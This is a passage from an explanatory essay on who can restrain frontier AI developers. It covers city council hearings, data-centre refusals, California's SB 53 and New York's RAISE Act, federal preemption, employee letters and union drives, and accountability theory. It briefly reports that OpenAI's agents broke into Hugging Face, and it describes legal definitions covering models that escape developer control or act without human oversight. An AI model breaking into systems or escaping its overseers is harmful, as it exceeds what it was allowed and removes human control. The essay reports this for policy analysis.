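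If the bill passed, a developer could validate its models, stop serving New York City, or sue. AlleyWatch expects small companies to block customers in the city or launch later there. A large developer would lose more by leaving, because the city has about 8.5 million people and the headquarters of many banks. If it complied, it would probably validate the same model it sells everywhere else, so people outside the city would benefit too. But a developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only in its own offices in California would not be selling or deploying anything in New York City.

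The council's hearing on the package on 5 October lasted nearly ten hours. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part. Three of the companies had agreed to come after Menin's office warned them about subpoenas, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, told the council that kill switches might help in the short term, but he also called for a slowdown in frontier development, which no city can order.

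Menin asked each company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

SpaceXAI did not attend the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October, and the council subpoenaed it. Its representative appeared on 16 October, as did Devin Kim, a former employee who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports his claim that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training. The representative said under oath that she had not known of his dismissal or his allegations. Kim's figure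 is one former employee's account, but the hearing at least put the allegation to the company in public. The Frontier Model Forum has no power to do that, even to its own members.

The council was still considering all ten bills in mid-October, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. It does not appear to have voted on them by early December.

### What happens when a town refuses a data centre

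Local governments can restrict the buildings that hold AI chips. American voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A restriction can be a ban or a limit on noise or water use. Some councils have acted without a ballot. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year after residents objected to a large project near their drinking water wells.

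The developer of Project Blue, a data center planned on 290 acres near Tucson, Arizona, asked the city to annex the land so that the site could use city water for cooling. The city council unanimously refused in August 2025. The developer then kept the site, switched to air cooling, and arranged to buy power from the local electricity company. In December the state's utility regulator approved a supply of up to 286 megawatts. The city's refusal saved a good deal of water but did not reduce the planned computing power.

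A company can also move part of a project. After a long dispute over the gas turbines that powered xAI's first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the company put turbines for its second just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that technology companies routinely take advantage of differences between jurisdictions and of each place's wish to favour its own economy. A town that wants the tax revenue will often accept a project that its neighbour turned down.

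Local opposition delays a company very little unless nearly every town refuses. Suppose a company applies to one town at a time, each application takes three months, and each town refuses with probability p. The company can then expect p/(1 − p) refusals before a town accepts. That is one refusal and a three-month delay if half of all towns refuse, and nine refusals and more than two years if nine in ten do. A company can shorten the delay by applying in several places at once, which is common enough that a Texas law of 2025 makes large electricity users disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state.

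The delay to one building also overstates the delay to AI. Say the refused site would have provided a fraction f of the developer's computing power, and that its computing power grows by a factor of g each year. Without the site, the developer reaches any given level of computing later by:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g

If a site provides a fifth of a developer's computing power and that total triples each year, losing the site would delay the developer by about two and a half months. Losing half the total would mean a delay of about seven and a half months. Both estimates assume that no replacement opens in the meantime. The developer could also protect its largest training run by giving customers less computing power, so the shortage might lead to slower service or higher prices.

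Refusals reduce total computing only if sites with electricity are the industry's scarcest resource. If chips are scarcer, they go to another building. A decision about the electricity grid can therefore have more effect than one about a plot of land. Texas's pause on grid approvals applies across a whole network, so a company cannot avoid it by moving to the next county. It can still move to another state or generate its own power, as xAI did with its turbines.

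Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centres, estimated that this opposition blocked $18 billion worth of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Many of the blocked projects may have moved elsewhere, so $18 billion is an upper limit on the construction the country as a whole lost.

### What the opponents want

Most of these campaigns are about electricity bills, water, noise and property values, and few raise AI risk. Crowell & Moring mention one exception, William Lawrence, a Democrat newly elected to Congress from Michigan, who built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

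The difference in motive matters because companies can pay to settle the usual complaints. A bill in the House, the No Harm Data Centers Act, would make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. If it passed and worked, people living near a data centre would have much less to object to, but the models trained there would be no less dangerous. An alliance between people worried about their water and people worried about AI might therefore dissolve once companies offered the first group enough to satisfy them.

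A town that did want to act on AI risk would also run into legal trouble. Planning boards generally have to justify a refusal by the building's effects on its surroundings, such as traffic, noise or the water supply. A board that refused a permit because a model might help somebody make a biological weapon would struggle to defend the decision in court.

A city might do better to bargain, for example by offering land or cheap water on condition that any AI developer using the site publishes its audits. But the company that builds a data centre is often not the one that will use it, and officials may not be free to discuss who will. In Tucson, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements about Project Blue's intended user. Meeting the condition would also have to cost the developer less than moving to a town without one.

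### Did city climate networks cut emissions?

Supporters of city action often point to climate networks. The best known, C40, has nearly 100 large cities as members and expects each to adopt and carry out a climate plan. C40 has said that about three quarters of its members are cutting emissions per person faster than their countries are. But big cities tend to have good public transport and shrinking heavy industry, so they might have outpaced their countries even without C40.

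In *Performance determinants show European cities are delivering on climate mitigation* (2020), Angel Hsu and colleagues assessed a similar European network more carefully. They compared the progress of 1,066 cities in the EU Covenant of Mayors, whose members promise to cut emissions by a set amount, with the pace each city needed to meet its own 2020 target. About 60% were on track, which is a respectable result for a voluntary promise.

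The study compared members with their own targets, not with similar cities outside the network, so it doesn't show that the network caused the cuts. Emissions were also falling across the EU at the time because of cleaner electricity and national policies. In *Do city climate plans reduce emissions?* (2012), Adam Millard-Ball used data from California to test the effect of city climate plans. Cities with plans had more green buildings, spent more on walking and cycling, and diverted more waste from landfill than cities without them, but he found little evidence that the plans were responsible. Cities whose residents cared about the environment adopted plans and also took these measures, and would probably have done so without a plan.

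The same may be true of cities that join an AI coalition. One city's emissions cuts help a little on their own, but turning away a data centre achieves almost nothing if the same chips run the same training job in the next state. The climate networks are a better model for cities' own use of AI, such as testing a benefits system for errors and sharing the results with other cities.

### Two states write rules for developers

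California and New York have passed laws that regulate AI developers directly. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025. The legislature then rewrote it to match California's law more closely, and the governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

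| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
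| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and disclosing whether outsiders took part. It may not make false statements about these risks or punish employees who report them.

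SB 53 also covers companies' internal use of their models, the stage that outsiders see least. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. The summaries are confidential, but they give someone outside the company this information for the first time.

Neither law sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop. The original RAISE Act came closer because it banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's text of that version defined "deploy" to include both offering a model to others and using it for anything other than training and testing. The rewritten act dropped the ban, and the Senate's text of it defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party.

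These laws mostly make a developer's promises legally binding for as long as it keeps making them. If Anthropic had broken its old pledge to pause while the pledge was still in its framework, California could have fined it. But a developer may drop a pledge, as Anthropic did, if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The fines are small too. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, while the EU could fine the same company $300 million. The state laws probably work mostly through embarrassment and through lawsuits in which an injured person can cite a framework that the developer failed to follow.

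Both laws have effects well outside their states. Several leading developers are based in California, and anyone in the world can read a framework published for Californian officials. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which covers almost any model with customers there. KSAT notes that governors' power is limited because AI crosses state lines, but this also extends the states' influence, because a developer that has to write an incident report for New York has already done most of the work needed to inform everyone else.

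A state can sometimes regulate an industry spread across the country, although a developer might argue otherwise because the Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

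SB 53 also limits Californian cities. It cancels any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, wanted to copy New York City's bills, this clause would block any parts that regulate how those developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Can Washington cancel state laws?

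Congress can preempt California's rules, as California preempted those of its cities. The technology industry has wanted this for years, arguing that a different law in each state costs too much. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that a single national standard would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Most of those have nothing to do with frontier models, and the two that matter most here use the same thresholds, so frontier developers don't face very different rules from state to state.

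The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium attached to a budget bill in 2025. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Under the order, the Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws could lose some federal broadband money.

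An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. It can only direct officials to challenge the law in court, where the state may win, and to withhold federal money if Congress has allowed that. The administration's order also asked officials to draft a national law for Congress, but to leave in place state rules on data centre infrastructure and government purchasing, which are the state powers that restrain developers least.

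The drafts in Congress have had the same tendency. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years but spared laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an accompanying document listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those to be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the national version. New York City's Intro 2602 might have survived a clause that displaced California's SB 53, because it covers the sale and deployment of models.

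The draft also shows what the states had already achieved. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, and it defined a catastrophic risk using California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. State legislators had in effect tested the wording for Congress, which is one of the advantages Ostrom claimed for having many centres of decision.

The revised bill became the FRONTIER Act, and its section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a summary of a new version that turns this clause into a minimum standard, so state laws that protect people better than the federal one would remain in force.

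Incident reporting deadlines show the difference. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. If the federal rule were a ceiling, it would replace New York's 72-hour deadline. If it were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, and only California's 15-day deadline would have to change. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another, such as a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. A judge would probably then have to decide which law protects people better.

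Trahan had not released the full text of the new version by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues note that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Trump could also veto any bill, and he has spent a year trying to weaken state laws. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more states, so states will probably pass more laws like New York's before Congress decides whether to allow them.

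## Can organised employees and scientists impose restraint?

Employees can put pressure on a developer without waiting for a legislature. They know what the company is training long before an auditor or official does, and the best of them are very hard to replace. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind's human resources staff worry so much about losing researchers that the lab hasn't laid anyone off in years.

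This leverage may not last. Some of the DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to organise now, before the company can claim that AI could do their jobs too. Staff also have more leverage as a group than individually, since a lab can usually manage without one researcher. Two American episodes show what staff can achieve when many object at once.

### What Google gave up, and for how long

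In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The US military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google dropped its ban on AI weapons in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, although more than 600 employees objected. Protest had also become riskier by then, because Google had fired dozens of workers in 2024 after sit-ins over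 Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

The 2018 protest succeeded against one contract at one company. But the signatories only persuaded Google to adopt a policy, which the company could change, and they left no organisation that could object on their behalf seven years later.

### When OpenAI's staff defeated its board

OpenAI's staff won faster, but their opponent was the non-profit board that controlled the company and was supposed to restrain it. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove him.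 Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

The threat was believable because the staff had little to lose by carrying it out. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. They might have lost more by staying under the old board, since Altman's removal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

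A law firm that investigated for OpenAI later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused Sam Altman's dismissal. Still, although the board had the legal power to stop the company, it could not use that power when nearly all the staff opposed it. A future board that wanted to halt a profitable model would have reason to expect the same response.

Employees who want their company to slow down can't easily copy the tactic, because moving together to a faster rival would speed up the race they are protesting against. Their best threat is to stop work, but no competitor will pay them to do that.

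### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. It says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

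thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to build the means to slow AI development, not to slow it yet. The wording let people sign without agreeing on how soon a slowdown would be necessary.

The website listed 1,171 signatories at first and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) gave the count. They were unusually senior for a staff letter:

- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed with four other co-founders.
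- OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed.
- So did Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.
- Employees of Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines also took part, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said the same day that the industry might have to pace development. In September Amodei published his three steps, and subscribers suing the companies over an alleged slowdown cited the letter in their complaint. The government has done much less of what the signatories wanted, and its September accord with the companies did not restrict the pace of development.

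The letter demanded nothing of the employers, which helps explain why they could endorse it. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. If the White House had replied with a draft treaty, nobody could have said whether the signatories as a group accepted it.

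### What a letter can start

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An engineer who privately favours a slowdown may say nothing because she thinks she is alone, and her silence makes colleagues who agree with her think they are alone too.

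The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on such expectations. Suppose 100 engineers are considering whether to refuse work on a dangerous training run. One will refuse alone, another will join once one person has refused, another once two have, and so on up to the last engineer, who will join once 99 have. All 100 end up refusing. But if the engineer who would have joined after one refusal needs two instead, nobody follows the first engineer and the training run goes ahead, although the group's opinions have hardly changed.

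An open letter can help employees discover how many colleagues agree with them. Earlier in 2026, Google and OpenAI employees used one to oppose government pressure over military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their argument that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". But signing a letter is much easier than refusing to work, so a signature doesn't show that an employee would do the latter.

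A union can hold a secret ballot to find out how many members support a strike before anyone takes the risk. It can call the strike only if enough members vote for it, and give them some pay while it lasts. It can also authorise negotiators to accept an offer, and it will still exist if the company later breaks the deal. Unlike 1,324 signatories, a union therefore meets the conditions for a collective agent.

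### DeepMind's union drive

The most advanced attempt to unionise a frontier lab is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026, employees there asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly reported that 98% backed the request in a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, but the vote did not measure support among other staff. Google refused the request on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026).

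The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides such disputes in Britain, to allow a ballot of about 1,000 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that a vote of 1,200 employees was coming soon, but the committee does not appear to have announced a ballot by then. If a majority of those voting say yes, Google will have to bargain with the unions.

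Google won't necessarily have to bargain about what DeepMind builds. Under the British law on compulsory recognition, a union can insist on negotiating only pay, hours and holidays, and anything else needs the employer's agreement. The employees want Google to stop letting Israel and the US military use its AI, to set up an independent ethics body and to give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. DeepMind's managers reportedly hold that these subjects fall outside the negotiations, and under the default rule they seem to be right.

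A strike over the same demands would be legally risky too, because British law protects unions only in disputes about matters such as working conditions. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that the union could have demanded a contract term letting its members refuse such work, which is very close to the right DeepMind's employees want. Later judges doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute so easily.

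The drive is also mostly about military customers rather than the speed of development. A recognised union could take up pacing later if its members wanted it to. A new law has made recruiting easier by giving British unions a right of access to workplaces, and Google is letting another union, Prospect, recruit in its offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). In the United States, Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but the company does not recognise it for collective bargaining.

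### Walking out alone

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of helping to train models there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that it might cut corners under more pressure.

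Two safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, announced within days of each other that they had left Google DeepMind. Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that both thought AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. Engels joined METR, an outside evaluator that can now use his skills.

Resignations can also weaken the cautious side inside a lab. If 20 of 100 researchers favour slowing down and ten of them leave, the cautious share falls from 20% to about 11%, and their replacements may be less worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. An employee who stays can still object to the next training run if the company tolerates dissent.

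It is hard to say what Coxon's resignation changed. Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared a few days later, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, so the resignation may not have prompted the essay. The resignation more clearly raised public attention, and it helped bring Coxon before New York's city council.

### The price of speaking

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned his first shares. Many of his colleagues have more to lose. An engineer with $3 million of shares would lose $600,000 if a slowdown cut the company's value by a fifth. Shareholding therefore gives staff a personal interest in avoiding a slowdown, even if none of them faces retaliation.

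Companies have also used shares to discourage criticism. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused to sign. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published a letter asking to be protected if they warned of serious risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

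DeepMind's British contracts contained a similar lifetime ban. It became public in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch spoke about it after resigning over military work. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who left, and the company removed the post-employment part for new hires. Existing contracts were unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, although Steinhorn reports that the company is considering changing those too.

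In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term so far as it would stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or another listed wrong. The conditions are stricter for going to the press than for telling the employer or a regulator. An engineer who reports that managers ignored a failed safety test would have a good claim to protection, but one who says that the whole industry is moving too fast might not, because that is closer to an opinion than a disclosure of information.

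California's SB 53 has a similar limit. Its whistleblower provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. Developers may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The European Union extended its whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationally, but it does not appear to have become law.

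These laws all protect individuals who disclose information, but none of them gives a group of employees the right to stop a training run while someone investigates.

### Two pauses in biology

Scientists have twice agreed to stop a dangerous kind of experiment without a law requiring it. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers stopped trying to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Two laboratories had already produced strains that spread through the air between ferrets.

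| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 11 scientists made the request and others followed it | 39 researchers, including the heads of both laboratories |
| How long it held | About seven months | About a year, after a planned 60 days |
| Who enforced it | Nobody formally; colleagues, journals and funders mattered | The same |
| Why it ended | A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules | Signatories judged that they had explained the benefits and that some countries had rules ready |

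Nobody is known to have broken either pause. Both were promised by the people who would have done the experiments. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI, but most of them were not doing that training, and no leading lab stopped.

A biologist would also have gained little by cheating, because scientists benefit from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. An AI developer can profit from a secret training run for months. Biologists' restraint seemed weaker once money was involved. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not yet approved for such work.

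The US government followed both pauses with rules for the research it funded. The NIH, which paid for much of the research affected by the first pause, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. In 2013, American-funded H5N1 researchers had to wait for new federal rules after their colleagues elsewhere could resume. The following year the US government stopped funding a wider group of experiments on influenza and related dangers, and that pause lasted until 2017. Frontier developers pay for their own research, so no funding agency can impose such conditions on them.

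The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could still try something like Berg's letter. They might promise not to let a model direct the training of its successor until outsiders had tested the safeguards. This promise would be narrower and easier to define than a general slowdown. But because the scientists work for competing companies, it would carry much the same antitrust risk as an agreement between their employers. Their employers could also overrule or replace them, unless enough staff refused to do the work.

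## To whom would these bodies answer?

Each body below the state answers to somebody, but rarely to most of the people it would protect. For example, scientists who agreed among themselves to hold back a dangerous model would have to explain the decision to their employers, but not to a hospital patient in Kenya whom the model might put at risk.

### What counts as answering to someone

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional tribunal. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually can't punish a government agency, but can report it to a parliament that will put pressure on the minister.

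This definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. Publishing a safety report is transparency, which helps a forum but does not create one. Consulting the public before writing a rule is participation, which shapes the decision, whereas accountability comes afterwards. Bovens accepts informal and even self-imposed duties to give an account, such as a voluntary audit, but he does not count an actor as accountable if it is free to give whatever account it likes.

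Some scholars think a forum can hold an organization accountable through explanation and debate alone. Bovens also requires the possibility of consequences, though they can be as mild as bad publicity. By his test, New York City's hearing on SpaceXAI did count as accountability, though of a modest kind, because the council subpoenaed the company, questioned its representative under oath, and could legislate if it disliked the answers.

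A forum also has to decide whom to blame when many people contributed to a failure. It can blame the organisation as a whole, the person in charge, every member equally, or each person for their own part. Bovens finds the last option the fairest, but outsiders can identify an organisation much more easily than the engineer who ignored a warning. Blaming every member equally suits only small groups that decide together, such as a cabinet or perhaps a five-person safety panel.

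### Seven ways to hold power to account

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, identify seven mechanisms that work across borders to some extent:

- **Hierarchical:** superiors discipline or remove subordinates within an organisation.
- **Supervisory:** one organisation oversees another, as governments oversee the World Bank.
- **Fiscal:** funders demand reports and can withhold money.
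- **Legal:** courts make people justify their actions under formal rules.
- **Market:** investors and customers take their money elsewhere.
- **Peer:** similar organisations judge one another and may stop cooperating.
- **Public reputational:** bad publicity costs an organisation prestige and support, even where nothing else restrains it.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish two views of who is entitled to use such mechanisms. On the delegation view, power-holders answer to whoever gave them their power. On the participation view, they answer to the people their decisions affect. The World Bank can satisfy the US Treasury, which helps fund and run it, while ignoring poor people whose homes a Bank-funded dam will flood. A consortium could likewise satisfy every company that pays its fees and still have no duty to anyone a member's model might harm.

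Giving everyone affected a vote would not work. Grant and Keohane point out that anyone who buys petrol would then be entitled to take part in OPEC's meetings. The law within a country determines who belongs to the public and how they can vote, but no such public exists for the whole world, and few people follow global affairs closely enough to act as one.

National democracy makes a regulator accountable to only some of the people it affects. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic American regulator would leave the other 96% without a vote. It might also treat them worse than Americans. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 was aimed at foreign nationals, who could not vote anyone in Washington out of office over it.

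Companies themselves answer only weakly to outsiders. Shareholders have little reason to object to conduct that earns them money at other people's expense. Consumers can have more effect, as Nike found in the 1990s when campaigners attacked the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. They could put the same pressure on a developer with a popular chatbot, but they can't boycott a model it uses only internally. Keohane (2008), in *Complex accountability and power in global governance*, concludes that multinational companies need institutional links with advocacy groups to hear demands in time and respond. Such links would help a developer that wanted to listen, but they wouldn't oblige it to do so.

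Advocacy groups are also an imperfect substitute for the people they speak for. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar, an oil installation, at sea. It claimed that 5,000 tons of oil were on board but later admitted that this was a large overestimate. Most such groups answer mainly to their donors and members. An advocacy group would be a useful critic on an AI standards board, but people in countries such as Kenya or Peru could not vote it out.

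### A fair say and a good result

A body can be legitimate because the people it affects had a fair say in its decisions, or because it solves the problem it was set up to address. Political scientists call these input and output legitimacy. INPO, the American nuclear operators' safety body, has a decent claim to output legitimacy but hardly any claim to input legitimacy among people who live near reactors.

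Results are a poor basis for a standards body's legitimacy when disasters are rare, because even a lax body can go years without one. The public would have to judge the body largely by its methods, which few people can assess.

Technical skill does not make up for people's lack of a say either. The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that superior knowledge does not by itself entitle experts to rule. Suppose testers find that a model doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen but would also speed up research on cancer drugs. The testers know more than anyone about the pathogen risk, but they have no special knowledge of how many extra epidemic deaths would be worth accepting for earlier treatments. Those deaths may also fall on people who would not benefit from the treatments.

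Ordinary people can take part in such judgements if someone organises it well. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) describes how Taiwan's government responded to a wave of deepfake investment scams in 2024. The government recruited 447 people who reflected the population through a text-message lottery, and they deliberated online about what platforms should do. Support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points after participants considered the drawbacks. Nearly nine in ten wanted platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government had addressed their concerns in an anti-fraud law.

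A similar panel could decide how much risk a standards body should tolerate, and leave the testing to specialists. It could include people from many countries. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people by lot from around the world to discuss the climate crisis before the COP26 summit, but the governments at the summit had no duty to respond. Taiwan's panel had more influence because it advised a government that could pass a law and that voters could remove. Such participation improves a decision but gives participants no power over whoever carries it out.

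### Rating the arrangements that exist

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six governance arrangements: sentencing software in American courts, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI, the EU AI Act, international nuclear inspections (as a comparison), Britain's AI Security Institute, and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. He asked the same six questions about each:

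- Can the people bound by its decisions reasonably accept the reasons for them? (legitimacy)
- Do Bovens's conditions hold in practice? (accountability)
- Can an outside authority correct or stop the AI system? (corrigibility)
- Can affected people effectively challenge decisions? (non-domination)
- Does authority lie at the lowest level that can use it well? (subsidiarity)
- Would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? (resilience)

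Each answer was rated strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria. The developers' commitments did worst, failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, and strained on the other two. The medical device rules did best, rated strong on accountability and corrigibility and strained only on resilience. The British institute was rated adequate on accountability but failing on corrigibility, because it cannot require changes to a model or block its release.

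Rost attributes the developers' poor ratings to what he calls self-referential opacity, meaning that the same company writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results. Requiring the company to publish more would not solve this, because no outside body has the authority to act on what it publishes.

These ratings are one analyst's judgements, as Rost acknowledges, and another might rate the borderline cases differently. Six cases also can't show whether the developers did badly because their models are so capable or because their commitments are voluntary. For the large developers covered by California's SB 53, accountability seems closer to "strained" on Rost's scale than to "failing", because they must send the state summaries of internal risks and the state can fine them for breaking their own safety frameworks. The rating for legitimacy is harder to dispute, because each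 developer still decides what to promise in its framework.

Bovens's test gives more varied results for the bodies that might govern developers. The table uses one example of each type. Some of these bodies' internal rules are not public, and the licensed auditor would exist only if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act.

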